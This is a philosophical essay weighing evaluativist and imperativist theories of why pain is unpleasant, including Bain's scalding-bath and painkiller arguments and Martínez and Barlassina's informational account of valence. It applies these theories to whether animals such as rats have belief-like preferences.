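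A pain that represents badness must therefore belong to a type that tracked badness. Cutter and Tye define the badness of a bodily condition as its tendency to harm the body by stopping it from doing what it evolved to do. So a very unpleasant pain represents a cut as very bad because, among our ancestors, experiences of that type went with injuries likely to do serious harm.

Critics object that badness doesn't seem to cause pain. A cut may be much worse for you in a place full of bacteria than somewhere clean, but it would hurt just as much. Cutter and Tye reply that such cuts produce a strong reaction in us because they were dangerous to our ancestors. That explains why people tend to feel pain when cut, but it is less clear that it makes badness a cause of any particular pain. Bain regards the dispute as unresolved and doesn't think evaluativists have to settle it. A pain might represent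 badness because of its functional role rather than its cause, and it isn't clear that anyone has a satisfactory theory of how perceptions represent anything.

The definition of badness is a bigger problem for the basic argument. If Cutter and Tye are right, representing damage as bad is only representing it as likely to stop the body from working properly. A mechanic can think that a worn belt will stop an engine from working properly without minding. Bain mentions a similar worry, that harmfulness in this sense may not be enough to justify wanting the damage to end. If a rat's pain represents a burn as bad only in this sense, the pain is more like a description of the injury than a preference about it.

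Helm's version does better here because it requires a background concern for one's own safety. If you don't care about a vase, you won't regard a threat to it as bad for you, and the same may be true of your body. The rat's pain would then present the burn as bad for something the rat cares about, which is much closer to a preference. But the pain amounts to an evaluation only because the rat already had this concern before it was burnt. That fits the constitution reading of St. Jules's argument better than the identity reading.

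### Pain without distress

People with pain asymbolia, a rare disorder that results from brain damage, seem to have pain without this concern. If you stick a pin into the hand of someone who has it, he will say that he feels pain but it doesn't bother him. He may laugh, or turn his hand over so that you can prick the other side, as Bain describes in *What Makes Pains Unpleasant?* (2012). Evaluativists can say that his pain represents the damage but doesn't represent it as bad for him.

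This counts against theories on which unpleasant pain is just the perception of damage, since the man seems to perceive the damage without suffering. But it doesn't favour evaluativism over every alternative. Many philosophers think a pain is unpleasant because the person wants it to stop, and they can say that someone with asymbolia has the pain but not the desire.

Evaluativists may be better able to explain why people with asymbolia also fail to respond to threats that they don't report as painful, including spoken threats and dangers they can see. Colin Klein, another philosopher of pain, suggests that they have lost a basic kind of care for their own bodies. This would explain why they don't protect themselves, but not why their pain isn't unpleasant. Bain explains the lack of unpleasantness using Helm's idea that damage to your body can't seem bad for you if you don't care about your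 body. A single loss would then account for both symptoms, though Frédérique de Vignemont has argued against the appeal to a lack of care.

Asymbolia also limits what we can infer about animals. An animal might detect an injury, and even feel something we would call pain, without representing the injury as bad. So even if evaluativism is true, evidence that an animal detects injuries wouldn't show that it has belief-like preferences.

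### The foot in the scalding bath

Bain's main argument for evaluativism is about why people act when they are in pain. Suppose the bath is hot enough to hurt but not to trigger a reflex, and you lift your foot out. Your pain explains what you did by letting other people see why it seemed sensible to you, which is different from how the pressure of magma explains a volcanic eruption.

Bain calls a state that explains an action in this way a motivating reason, and distinguishes it from a justifying reason, which is a good reason to do something. If a train is going where you need to go but you don't believe it is, you have a justifying reason to board it but no motivating reason. You have only a motivating reason if you falsely believe that it is going there. Bain thinks that unpleasant pain is a reason of both kinds, and that it motivates you without any further desire, such as a general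 desire to avoid unpleasant experiences.

He then asks whether a desire for the pain to stop could do the same job. On the dispositional theory of desire, you would have this desire if you were disposed to do whatever you believed would stop the pain. Warren Quinn imagined a man who is similarly disposed to turn on any radio he believes is off. Suppose we know only that he has this disposition, thinks a particular radio is off, and thinks that moving his finger will turn it on. We can predict what he will do, but we have no idea what he sees in doing it. If we learned that he expected to enjoy it, his behaviour would start to make sense.

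If the unpleasantness of your pain were only a disposition to stop the pain, lifting your foot out of the bath should be as puzzling as switching on the radios. It would also be hard to say why unpleasant pain is bad for you, since being disposed to do something isn't obviously bad. John Locke called desire an "uneasiness", so someone might reply that the disposition is itself unpleasant. But that reply is circular, because the disposition was meant to explain the unpleasantness.

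Suppose it strikes the man as good that radios should be on. This is a strange opinion, but it gives us some idea of his point of view. Similarly, if the state of your foot strikes you as bad, we can understand why you lift it out. Bain concludes that pain needs evaluative content to explain people's actions as it does.

The argument works well against the view that desires are mere dispositions, but it's less clear that evaluation is the only alternative. Someone who thinks that pain feels awful without representing anything can say that the awful feeling is enough for us to understand why you lifted your foot. Bain suspects that any conception of desire that leaves out evaluation will fail in the same way as the dispositional one, but he doesn't examine them all.

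The argument is also harder to apply to a rat. When a rat limps away from a hot plate, we have to decide whether it has a point of view from which limping away makes sense, or only a strong disposition to do so. Anyone who doubts that animals can act for reasons will probably choose the second description, and Quinn's example doesn't show that they would be wrong.

### The Humean objection

The claim that pain both represents and motivates conflicts with the Humean theory of motivation, on which beliefs move people only with the help of a desire. Humeans have used this theory to argue that moral opinions can't be purely judgements, because moral opinions motivate people and judgements don't. Bain thinks that a parallel argument has influenced philosophers of pain, even though nobody seems to have stated it:

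1. Unpleasant pains motivate.
2. Truth-apt states, which can be correct or incorrect about how things are, do not motivate.
3. So unpleasant pains are not purely truth-apt states.

The conclusion would rule out evaluativism, which explains unpleasantness entirely by what the pain represents. It would also explain why so many philosophers have tried to add a desire or a command to their accounts of pain.

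Bain accepts the first premise and rejects the second. People in pain do sometimes stay still, but they may not know what would help, or may have a stronger motive for not moving. So he turns to Michael Smith's argument that beliefs are inert. Smith observed that a belief tends to disappear when the believer perceives that it is false. If you believe there is beer in the fridge but open it and see none, you stop believing it. A state that aimed to change the world wouldn't disappear in this way, so beliefs can't have that aim.

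Bain grants for the sake of argument that this is true of beliefs, but says it isn't true of perceptions. A straight stick half under water can look bent while it feels straight to the hand, and neither experience gets rid of the other. So Smith's argument gives us no reason to think that perceptions can't motivate. Bain finds it natural to suppose that being struck by the bad state of your own body moves you to do something about it. He admits there is far more to say on both sides, but thinks the Humeans now need a better argument.

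This reply removes one reason for the second premise without showing that the premise is false. It also causes trouble for St. Jules, because the reply depends on pain being unlike belief. If the rat's pain were a belief that its paw is in a bad state, Smith's argument would apply to the pain, and a defender of the basic argument would need a different reply.

### The body, the situation or the pain itself?

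People in pain often say that the pain is bad, which suggests that they represent the pain itself as bad. Some philosophers identify a pain's unpleasantness with the person's dislike of it, and disliking a pain might be having the impression that its continuing would be bad. This view also makes sense of lifting your foot out of the bath. Bain rejects it because the impression could never be wrong. A pain is bad because it is unpleasant, so if it is unpleasant because it strikes you as bad, then it is bad because it strikes you as bad. Bain thinks that a representation must be capable of being false, so an impression that guarantees its own truth doesn't represent how things are.

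This principle isn't obvious, because the thought "I am thinking" can't be false when someone thinks it but still seems to be about something. Bain also has an objection that doesn't depend on the principle. On this view, pain is unpleasant because we dislike it, and Bain objects that this gets the explanation backwards, since we would normally say that we dislike pain because it is unpleasant.

He avoids both problems by making the body the object of the evaluation. Your pain represents the state of your foot as bad for you, and this makes the pain unpleasant. The state of your foot and the pain are bad in different senses. The pain can also misrepresent your foot, just as the pain of the rat with the nerve injury misrepresents its paw.

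An unpleasant pain might instead represent the person's whole situation as bad. During the Anzio landings of 1944, Henry Beecher found that soldiers in hospital felt less pain than civilians with similar injuries, and that their pain was less unpleasant. He suspected this was because their wounds had got them away from the battlefield. On Bain's account, the soldiers' judgement that they were lucky to be wounded influenced their experience of the body, making the wound itself feel less bad. Other researchers, including Patrick Wall and Ronald Melzack, have doubted Beecher's explanation. People often feel no pain for some time after an injury, even in accidents they don't think of as lucky.

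Some unpleasant emotions seem to evaluate the situation. Bain suggests that when you fear a spider, your situation strikes you as dangerous, and that when you grieve, a death strikes you as bad for you. Bodily pain is much narrower. A rat with a burnt paw would represent its paw as being in a bad state, but would not represent the plate or its life in the laboratory as bad. Any preference the rat has about the plate must involve something more, such as what it has learned about where burns come from.

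A rat's pain may not represent its paw as damaged. In *Towards Affective-Evaluativism*, Jonathan Mitchell (2024) argues that people in pain sense a disturbance, something going on in a part of the body. We get our idea of disturbance from bodily sensation, whereas we get our idea of damage mainly from things that no longer do what they are for, such as a broken lock. Mitchell's view makes evaluativism easier to apply to animals, since a rat needn't have any idea of how paws are supposed to work. It may also help with a difficulty in Cutter and Tye's version. If a pain already represents the foot as damaged, it's hard to see what representing the damage as likely to do harm adds.

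### Why take a painkiller?

If an unpleasant pain represents your body as being in a bad state, taking a painkiller seems unreasonable, because it removes the representation and not the bad state. Murat Aydede, Michael Brady, Matthew Fulkerson and Hilla Jacobson have raised versions of this objection. Suppose you learn that you are seriously ill, and that this is bad for you. The illness is bad, and so is any anxiety the news causes, but believing the news doesn't seem to be a further harm. So it is unclear why it should be bad to have an experience that represents your foot as being in a bad state.

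Pain seems to be bad partly because it is unpleasant, and not only because of its effects, such as interrupting what we are trying to do. *Why Take Painkillers?* (Bain, 2017) supports this with the story of Stan, who has had a long and happy life and is calmly expecting a painless death within minutes. He is walking barefoot on a beach, watching the sun set. In one version, he steps on a sharp stone, which hurts intensely for a moment but does no damage and doesn't upset him. The pain distracts him, and he misses the end of the sunset. In another version, a rustle in the bushes distracts him just as much. The first version seems slightly worse for Stan, and the only relevant difference is that his pain was unpleasant.

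Cutter and Tye say that unpleasantness is bad for us because we want not to feel it. They think this desire forms naturally in a mind that is working properly, because it helps us avoid harm. Bain objects by imagining Strangelove, who is in agony and wants the unpleasantness for its own sake. Cutter and Tye have to say that her agony isn't bad for her. They can add only that her mind isn't working as it should. Babies are a more realistic problem, because they may be unable to have desires about their own experiences, but their pain is surely bad for them. The same is true of any animal that can feel pain but can't think about its own mind.

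Bain prefers to say that an unpleasant pain is bad in itself because of the way it represents badness. You can judge that an apple is red with your eyes shut, but making that judgement doesn't feel like seeing a red apple. Similarly, judging that your foot is in a bad state doesn't feel like encountering its badness, as you seem to when it hurts. Bain argues that whatever explains the first difference will also explain the second. Philosophers don't yet agree on what explains the first, so he is relying on an explanation that others still have to provide.

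Bain thinks that your pain moves you to take your foot out of the water, while a separate desire to be rid of the unpleasantness moves you to take a painkiller. He borrows a point from Wittgenstein, who noted that a punch in the stomach might end your desire for an apple, but it isn't what you wanted. Similarly, a painkiller can end your pain without doing anything about your foot.

If this is right, a rat's pain could motivate it to protect its paw but not to seek relief from the pain. The rat would need a further attitude towards its own experience to want relief. So the belief-like preference it gets from its pain is rather different from the preference not to be in pain that we would probably ascribe to it.

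### Does evaluative content make a pain bad to undergo?

In *Can Evaluativism about Unpleasant Pains meet the Normative Condition?*, Mitchell doubts that Bain has answered the objection. He looks for mental states that fit the evaluativist's description of unpleasant pain but aren't bad to be in. As a rough test, he asks whether we would pity someone just for being in such a state, apart from its causes and effects.

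Suppose Mitchell is in hospital with a broken leg, and morphine has completely numbed the pain. He thinks, "My broken leg is bad for me." His partner may well pity him for having a broken leg and being stuck in bed, but it would be odd to pity him for having that thought. So representing bodily damage as bad for oneself can't be enough to make a state unpleasant. The evaluativist will reply that only perceptions of badness are unpleasant.

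Mitchell then describes a soldier with so much adrenaline that he hasn't noticed a wound. When a comrade points it out, the soldier sees that his arm has been sliced open. The injury looks bad for him, but he feels no pain. The evaluativist can reply that the soldier is only seeing his arm, whereas an unpleasant pain is an awareness of one's body from the inside.

Mitchell's last example is a woman who has had asymbolia since birth. Doctors and psychologists teach her to think of certain bodily sensations as bad for her, and she learns to wince and pull away. After many years she no longer has to think about it. Her training has changed her experience, so that she now feels the disturbances in her body as bad for her. But because she has asymbolia, she doesn't find them unpleasant. An evaluativist has to say either that this couldn't happen or that she has learned to suffer.

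I expect most evaluativists would say this couldn't happen, and the example gives them little reason to think otherwise. Mitchell stipulates that the woman feels the disturbances as bad in the relevant way and that they aren't unpleasant, but the dispute is about whether both can be true. He accepts that the example isn't decisive.

His examples do show that evaluative content explains less than it first seemed to. The evaluativist first explained unpleasantness in terms of what a pain represents, but after two replies much of the explanation depends on how the pain represents it. If only unpleasant pain represents badness in the right way, we don't independently understand what is meant to explain the unpleasantness. Mitchell has since proposed keeping the evaluative content but adding that unpleasant pain involves a special, affective way of being aware of one's body.

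### Carruthers on valence

St. Jules's argument covers shame, fear and low moods as well as bodily pain. In *On Valence*, Peter Carruthers (2023) defends an evaluativist theory of all of them. He holds that valence is a nonconceptual representation of adaptive value, which is roughly how much something tends to help or harm an organism's survival and reproduction. The representation is graded, so a stronger feeling represents a greater value. Carruthers compares it to our sense of number. We can see that one flock has more birds than another without counting, and many animals can do something similar without a concept of number. He thinks an animal could likewise have an impression that one thing is worse than another without a concept of badness.

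According to Carruthers, an emotion or pain usually begins with an appraisal, an often automatic and unconscious assessment of something in the body or the environment. Evolution has fixed the value of some things, such as food when you are hungry and damage to your tissues, but people and animals learn the value of others. If you are violently sick after eating a chicken salad, you may find the thought of chicken disgusting for weeks. The appraisal then produces effects including valence, urges to act, and bodily changes such as a faster heartbeat.

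Valence has three main roles:

- In decisions, a person or animal imagines the options and responds to each with some degree of positive or negative valence. Unless there is a conflict with existing goals, the option with the highest overall valence generally wins.
- In learning, valence corrects expectations. If an apple is more enjoyable than you expected, your brain raises the value that it stores for eating apples.
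- In attention, valence helps to select what becomes conscious. Someone who is proofreading a dull article may come across the word "island" and suddenly find herself thinking of a holiday in the Caribbean, because her memories of it have positive valence.

Carruthers also uses these roles to argue that valence represents value. Choosing the option with the highest valence is useful only because valence carries information about what is good or bad for the organism. On several leading theories of mental representation, a signal represents something if carrying information about it explains why the signal has its role. On this view, a feeling can come to represent badness because of how the brain uses it, as well as what causes it.

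Depression is a harder case, because it needn't be about anything in particular. Carruthers suggests that when a depressed person looks at a bank of azaleas and feels nothing, her failure to feel the usual joy seems bad to her. This requires her to notice what she is failing to feel, which a rat might not be able to do. He adds that the listless state of her body can also seem bad, and this explanation would be easier to extend to animals.

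Bain thinks an unpleasant pain motivates you by itself, but Carruthers thinks valence motivates people only indirectly, by influencing their decisions and attention, and that appraisals separately produce urges to act. If Carruthers is right, a rat may guard its burnt paw because of an urge that isn't part of the unpleasantness. A change in what the rat learns or chooses would then be better evidence than guarding that it represents something as bad.

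His theory also applies widely, since he says scientists attribute valence to every organism that can learn what is good or bad for it, including many insects and even snails. But he doesn't think valence has to be conscious, since it can help to make an unconscious memory conscious. A snail could therefore have valence without feeling anything. On St. Jules's definition, it would then have no belief-like preferences, even if it represented value well.

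### Would this make pain a belief?

If evaluativism is true, it supports much of the basic argument. Unpleasant pain would represent something as bad, and could do so correctly or incorrectly. This would not require a concept of badness, so animals could have unpleasant pain too. But most evaluativists compare unpleasant pain to perception rather than belief. Norton Nelkin may be an exception. Mitchell reads him as holding that unpleasant pain consists in a judgement that bodily damage is bad for oneself, but Bain says Nelkin used judgements to explain pain, not its unpleasantness.

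Bain answers the painkiller objection by saying that encountering the badness of your foot hurts in a way that judging it to be bad does not. This answer would be harder to defend if pain were itself a judgement, because he would then have to explain why some judgements hurt and others with the same content don't.

Carruthers separates feeling from judgement too. He says the pleasure of anticipating a slice of chocolate cake will lead you to judge that eating it would be good. He also says that a trainee doctor and an experienced one can both see that a terrible injury is bad, but only the trainee finds it unpleasant to look at. This supports the causal reading of the basic argument, on which feelings produce beliefs about value, at least in creatures that have the concepts of good and bad. If rats don't have these concepts, a burn might feel bad to a rat without leading it to judge that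 anything is bad.

St. Jules partly anticipated this, as he allowed that some belief-like preferences might be appearances of value and not strictly beliefs. Evaluativism supports that weaker claim much better. A burnt paw could seem bad to a rat in roughly the way a stick in water looks bent to us, whether or not we believe it is.

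## Could unpleasantness be a command instead of an evaluation?

Imperativists think that feelings such as pain are unpleasant because they have the content of a command, like "less of this!", and not because they present something as bad. Nobody issues the command, and it needn't be in words. Its content is about what to do rather than how things are, so it can't be true or false. The same goes for the order "Close the door!", unlike the sentence "The door is closed". If the door stays open, someone has disobeyed the order, but the order wasn't mistaken.

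If unpleasantness is a command, the basic argument faces a serious problem, because it relies on displeasure being a negative representation that can be correct or incorrect. A rat's pain from a burnt paw would be a command to do something about the burn rather than a judgement that the burn is bad, and commands can't be correct or incorrect. Both theories predict that the rat will limp away, so watching it do so doesn't help us decide between them.

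### What is the command?

Colin Klein proposed in *An imperative theory of pain* (2007) that a pain is a command to stop what you are doing, such as putting weight on a sprained ankle. He later compared pain with thirst and hunger. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his 2015 book, *What the Body Commands*, he treats thirst as a command to drink, which keeps the body's water and salt in balance, and pain as the same kind of signal.

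In Klein's later theory, the command to protect your ankle isn't what makes a sprain unpleasant. Carruthers says that Klein openly lacks a theory of unpleasantness. But Martínez (2021), in *Imperative Transparency*, finds one in Klein's book, in which pain is unpleasant because a second mental state commands you not to have it.

Manolo Martínez does want to explain unpleasantness. In the version he gives in *Pain as Reasons*, an unpleasant pain has the content "See to it that bodily damage *d* does not exist." If you are standing in a scalding bath, you can comply by lifting your foot out, but not by taking a painkiller.

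Luca Barlassina and Max Khan Hayward think that the command is about the experience. In *More of me! Less of me!*, they say that an unpleasant experience has the content "Less of me!", where "me" refers to that type of experience. You would then comply by lifting your foot out, because that ends the pain, and taking a painkiller would do just as well.

They argue that when we are in pain, our first motivation is to get rid of the pain. Martínez replies that if you attend to what a toothache directs you to do, you find only a command about your tooth. He also doubts that evolution would produce a state whose whole purpose was to end itself. Such a state would help an animal only if the animal ended it by dealing with the threat to its body, so it seems simpler to say that the command is about the threat. Moods are harder for him to explain. *Beyond good and bad* (Barlassina 2020) describes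 Jean-Paul, who wakes up miserable without knowing why and can't find anything his misery is about. He would like the misery to go away, although he has no injury to get rid of.

### What do feelings carry information about?

Martínez and Barlassina (2026), in *The informational profile of valence*, set this disagreement aside and argue that either version is better than evaluativism. They start with a general way to tell descriptions from commands. If you know that someone is looking at a leafy tree, you know quite a lot about what is in front of her but almost nothing about what she will do next. If you know instead that her brain has just prepared a particular hand movement, you can predict what she will do but can't tell much about her surroundings.

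Martínez and Barlassina turn this into two principles, which they treat as fallible guides, not definitions. On the first, a mental state describes if it is more informative about the world than about behaviour, and commands if the reverse is true. On the second, it describes if it occurs nearer to sensory input than to the production of behaviour, and commands if it occurs nearer to behaviour.

They apply the principles to a 1976 study by G. D. Mower, in which people judged how pleasant different temperatures felt. Low temperatures felt pleasant to people whose bodies were too hot and unpleasant to people whose bodies were too cold. So if you know only that a temperature feels pleasant to someone, you can't tell whether it is high or low, or whether she is too hot or too cold.

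A simplified case shows how the comparison works. Suppose that a woman's body is equally likely to be too hot or too cold, that her bath is equally likely to be hot or cold, and that she stays in whenever it feels pleasant:

| Her body | The bath | How it feels | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too cold | Hot | Pleasant | Stays in |
| Too cold | Cold | Unpleasant | Gets out |
| Too hot | Hot | Unpleasant | Gets out |
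| Too hot | Cold | Pleasant | Stays in |

The information that one thing carries about another is how much knowing the first reduces our uncertainty about the second. In symbols, *I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *Y*), where *H*(*X*) is our uncertainty about *X* and *H*(*X* | *Y*) is what remains of it once we know *Y*. A question with two equally likely answers has one bit of uncertainty, so before we know how the bath feels to her, we have one bit of uncertainty about whether it is hot or cold. Learning that it feels pleasant leaves hot and cold equally likely, so the feeling carries 1 − 1 = 0 bits about the bath's temperature. It also carries no information about her body temperature taken alone. But it settles whether she will stay in, so it carries 1 − 0 = 1 bit about her behaviour.

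An earlier model of pain by Martínez and Klein works similarly. According to *Report on Candidate Computational Indicators for Conscious Valenced Experience* (2024), in this model the best response to a bodily state depends on whether the body is inflamed. The same signal can therefore accompany one state in a normal body and a different state in an inflamed one, but it always leads to the same action.

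Martínez and Barlassina find the same pattern in models of decision-making. In their example, a hungry person imagines eating an apple, which gives her 5 units of pleasantness, and drinking water, which gives her 1, so she takes the apple. If she were thirsty, the apple would score −1 and the water 10, and she would take the water. The scores determine her choice in the model, but we can infer little about the apple from them. She might choose it because it looks delicious, because she expects to be hungry later, or because the water looks even worse.

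Their other example is learning. Pablo expects to love a carambola fruit, takes a bite and is disappointed, so the next one he sees excites him less. An evaluativist would say that he has lowered his estimate of the fruit, while an imperativist would say that the command to get more of it has become weaker. Martínez and Barlassina favour the imperativist description because of a model in which valence depends on how far someone is from his goals after an action. People in the model tend to do whatever they expect to bring them closer to their goals, so their valence is again a good guide to their behaviour.

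### Don't feelings also carry information about value?

An evaluativist can reply that the woman's feeling represents whether the bath is good for her, given the state of her body, rather than the bath's temperature. In the table, the bath is good for her in exactly the two cases where it feels pleasant. So the feeling carries one bit of information about value, as much as it carries about behaviour.

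Martínez and Barlassina anticipate this reply. They object that the supposed value is a disjunction of unrelated conditions: a cold body in a hot bath, or a hot body in a cold bath. Minds usually represent things that belong together, they argue, and the command "more of this" is as unified as a content could be. But the two conditions seem related, because in both the bath brings her body closer to a healthy temperature. An evaluativist can say that the pleasure represents this.

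Real feelings carry less information about both behaviour and value than the table suggests. Martínez and Barlassina mention a marathon runner who feels awful but intends to keep going, so her feeling is a poor guide to what she will do. Similarly, we can't tell from the apple's score of 5 whether someone will take it unless we know the water's score. Feelings can also be a poor guide to value, as when artificial sweeteners taste good without providing the energy that sweetness usually signals. Martínez and Barlassina don't calculate how much information actual feelings carry about each, and it isn't obvious that the amount would be greater for behaviour.

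Their other principle has a similar problem. The woman's pleasure occurs late, after her brain has combined information about the bath and her body. But a representation of whether the bath was good for her would also have to occur late, because it depends on combining the same information. Martínez and Barlassina themselves note that very abstract beliefs describe the world despite being far removed from the senses.

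Carruthers thinks that neuroscientific evidence supports evaluativism. If valence were a command to do something, he would expect it to depend on the parts of the brain that plan movements or maintain goals, but it depends partly on the orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the eyes that neuroscientists usually say represents the value of outcomes. Martínez and Barlassina reply that "get less of this" is neither a plan nor a goal, as the marathon runner shows. They add that "value" in these theories is a technical measure of preference, and that philosophers disagree about whether preferences are evaluations. John Broome, for instance, has treated them as evaluations, while David Lewis did not. This shows that we can't settle the matter from the neuroscientists' vocabulary, but it gives us no reason to prefer the command view either.

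### When a gentle touch is agony

Bain objects that commands can't explain why we have good reason to avoid unpleasant pain. If someone tells you to lift your foot, you may reasonably ask why you should. An imperativist could reply that pain has a kind of authority, because obeying its commands usually prevents injury.

*What Makes Pains Unpleasant?* tests this reply with a thought experiment in which an evil genius has rewired your brain so that injuries never hurt, but your lover's caresses are agonising. You know this, so you know that obeying your pain won't protect you from injury. You would still have an excellent reason to stop the caresses, and anyone could understand why you did. Bain concludes that this reason can't come from the pain being a reliable guide to injury. He also doesn't see what would be so bad about merely being told to stop what you are doing.

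Martínez replies that the rewired pain is like spam. It commands you to repair damage that doesn't exist, and is so intense that you can't pursue any other goal. His everyday example is Iris, who has a toothache late at night and has already booked a dentist for the morning. She can do nothing more about the tooth, but the pain keeps her from sleeping or studying, so it makes sense for her to take a painkiller. Doctors do something similar when they turn off warning systems that produce too many alerts.

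On this account, you should stop the caresses only because the pain gets in the way of other things. That doesn't explain why Stan's last walk on the beach is worse with a painful stone than with an equally distracting rustle in the bushes. Martínez accepts this sort of consequence, since he doubts that pain is bad in itself. Many people will find that harder to believe than any theory of what pain represents.

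People also often want relief before they know whether they can do anything about the injury. Barlassina and Hayward raise this against the comparison with spam, and Martínez answers that people avoid pain because of separate, anxiety-based ways of coping. Barlassina and Hayward don't need this answer, because on their view taking a painkiller is obeying the command. But they still have to explain why it's bad for someone to be in a state that commands its own removal. Bain faces a similar question from the painkiller objection, so neither theory easily explains why pain is bad to feel.

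### Urges, snails and car accidents

Carruthers has a different objection to Martínez's version. He thinks appraisals produce urges separately from unpleasantness, so he says a command to get away from an approaching bear would describe the urge to run, not the unpleasantness of the fear. Similarly, the rat's pain involves an urge to guard its paw, and that urge could be the only command there is.

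An imperativist can reply that "get less of this damage" is more general than an urge to run or to lick a paw, because it specifies what to achieve and leaves open how. But then we need some reason to think that this general command exists in addition to the specific urges. *Pain Experiences and Their Link to Action* raises a related problem for theories that say a pain is only a command. It examines which actions pain is supposed to command, and argues that no such theory can supply a command that meets its own standards.

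Barlassina and Hayward's version avoids the objection about urges, because nothing in an urge to run refers to an experience. But "Less of me!" does refer to an experience, and scientists attribute valence even to snails, while it is controversial whether any animals other than humans can represent mental states. Carruthers doesn't think this refutes the theory. The command might pick out the experience the way "this" picks out whatever someone is pointing at, which wouldn't require an animal to have a concept of experience. He adds that the philosopher Nicholas Shea has argued that signals involved in simple learning refer to other representations.

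Carruthers relies more on how we react to horrible things. People find it hard not to look at a gruesome accident, and he thinks the unpleasantness itself helps hold their attention. If the unpleasantness were a command to have less of the experience, it should make them look away. An evaluativist can easily explain why bad things attract attention, since it is useful to know about them.

Barlassina has a counterexample to evaluativism too. Villagers are celebrating a saint who helped to save their village. Her pride presents what she did as good, but it is unpleasant because she believes a servant of God should be humble. Carruthers explains this by saying that she also appraises her pride as a betrayal of her values, which makes her feel very bad about herself. Barlassina objects that she should then feel a mixture of pleasure and displeasure, but in his story she feels no pleasure. It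 isn't clear how much this shows, because Barlassina made up the saint, and an evaluativist can doubt that anyone's pride is entirely unpleasant.

### Can a feeling be both?

When a parent shouts "Dinner's ready!", the children learn both that the food is ready and that they should come to the table. The philosopher Ruth Millikan called representations that both describe and direct "pushmi-pullyu" representations, after the animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories with a head at each end.

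Carruthers argues that imperativists must at least accept that valence represents value, because its roles in decisions and learning already show that it does. Imperativists can add that valence is also a command, but he thinks they need to show that this addition explains something. He doesn't think it does, because we can describe how people choose and learn entirely in terms of represented value.

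Martínez and Barlassina allow for pushmi-pullyu states but deny that valence is one. On their principle, a state has both descriptive and imperative content only if it carries about as much information about the world as about behaviour. If it carries more about one, it has only the corresponding kind of content. This seems too strict. If a feeling is a good guide to whether something is harmful, it's hard to see why being an even better guide to what the animal will do would stop it from representing harm. The earlier model by Martínez and Klein supports a more modest conclusion, that pain signals are *predominantly* imperative. Such signals could still describe something.

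### What would be left of the basic argument?

The pushmi-pullyu view would suit St. Jules's basic argument, which requires pain to have the directions of fit of both a belief and a desire. A pushmi-pullyu state has both. The rat's pain would present the burn as bad and direct the rat to do something about it. As under evaluativism, we would still need to show that presenting the burn as bad in this way is judging it to be bad.

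If unpleasantness is only a command, the pain can't itself be a judgement on any account that requires judgements to be capable of being true or false. Such accounts include Shah and Velleman's and most versions of representationalism. The identity reading of St. Jules's argument would therefore fail on them.

A dispositional account of belief might allow the rat's pain to be a command and still help to constitute a belief about value, as on the constitution reading. The account treats the pain as only one part of a larger pattern. What the rat believes has to be true or false, but the reactions that make up the belief don't. A grimace, for example, is neither, but it can still be part of the pattern. However, a newborn rat in pain for the first time might have very little of the rest of the pattern.

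The causal reading doesn't depend on which theory is right. Carruthers points out that on both views, unpleasant feelings incline people to judge that things are bad. A child whose parents keep ordering her away from the stove may come to believe it is dangerous, even if they never say so. The rat might learn about the plate from its pain in a similar way, if it can form beliefs.

The expression reading is less promising. If you shout "Get off that ladder!", you reveal that you think the ladder is unsafe, so a command can express an opinion. But the opinion belongs to whoever gives the command. The rat only receives the command, and the mechanism that produces its pain presumably has no opinions.

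St. Jules might instead claim only that the rat's pain is a preference of some other kind. Martínez models commands as rankings of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. The command "Fix my computer, and the sooner the better!" ranks worlds where you fix it today above worlds where you fix it next week, and both above worlds where you never do. Iris's toothache likewise ranks worlds without the cavity above worlds with it. Her tiredness and her plan to study all night produce other rankings, and she has to combine all of these rankings before she can act.

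Martínez measures the distance between two rankings by counting the pairs of worlds that they put in opposite orders. The rankings *A*, *B*, *C* and *A*, *C*, *B* differ only in the order of *B* and *C*, so the distance between them is 1. Each of Iris's rankings *R*ᵢ also has a weight *w*ᵢ between 0 and 1. She acts on the ranking *S* that minimizes the total weighted distance from all of them, Σ *w*ᵢ*K*(*R*ᵢ, *S*), where *K* is the distance between two rankings. She can decide how much weight to give to studying, but has little control over the weight of her toothache. Martínez suggests that a pain's weight might vary only within a narrow range, such as 0.25 to 0.27.

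On this view, pain plays roughly the role in decision-making that it seemed to play in the dentist's chair, as one consideration among several and not an overall preference. The rat also has something that deserves to be called a preference, without needing any concepts. On Martínez's version, the rat would prefer not to have the burn, and on Barlassina and Hayward's, it would prefer not to have the pain. But ranking one world above another in this sense only means being under a command that favours the first. The rat could be under such a command without taking either world to be better, so its preference wouldn't be belief-like.

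## Do felt desires present their objects as good or bad?

The basic argument also covers felt desires. St. Jules suggests that a craving for a cigarette, or an urge to pull away from a drill, may itself be a judgement of value. Desires seem better candidates for this than moods, because a craving is always for something, whereas people can feel low about nothing in particular. But people also crave things they think are bad for them. If a craving is a judgement that a drug is good, someone who craves the drug but thinks it is bad is contradicting himself.

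### What a felt desire adds to displeasure

Suppose the rat's paw has healed, and the rat comes across the hot plate again. Nothing hurts now, but the plate stands out from the rest of the floor, and the rat tenses and turns away. If this feels like something to the rat, the rat has an aversive felt desire without the pain that first produced it.

The rat's desire has motivational salience, because the plate draws its attention as a threat. St. Jules thinks salience might be the only thing that all morally important felt desires have in common, and that a desire might be stronger the more it pulls on attention. The desire also makes the rat ready to act, even if it can't. For example, a rat stuck in a narrow tube could still feel averse to a plate in front of it. Unlike the pain, which was in the paw, the desire is about the plate.

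Displeasure can have an object too. *A Hedonic Subjectivism* (Pallies 2025) distinguishes taking pleasure in something from merely feeling pleasure because of it. If solar flares somehow made you feel pleasure, you would be taking pleasure in them only if you had a pleasant experience that represented a flare. The same goes for displeasure, so knowing what made an animal feel bad doesn't tell us what, if anything, seems bad to it.

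Pallies also argues that being averse to something is different from wanting its opposite. He imagines three violinists playing at a party. Newbie expects the guests to ignore her and would be thrilled if they listened. Diva takes an audience for granted and hates the idea of being ignored. Paycheck only wants her fee and doesn't care either way. Newbie and Diva would both prefer the guests to listen, but Newbie is mainly attracted to having an audience, while Diva is mainly averse to being ignored. Similarly, a rat that keeps away from the plate might be averse to the plate or attracted to the rest of the cage, and only an aversion could present the plate as bad.

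### Wanting and liking

Berridge's research distinguishes "wanting", or incentive salience, from both pleasure and cognitive desire. Researchers can measure pleasure without relying on reports by watching facial expressions. Babies lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape at something bitter, and apes, monkeys and rats have similar expressions. Berridge calls the positive reaction "liking".

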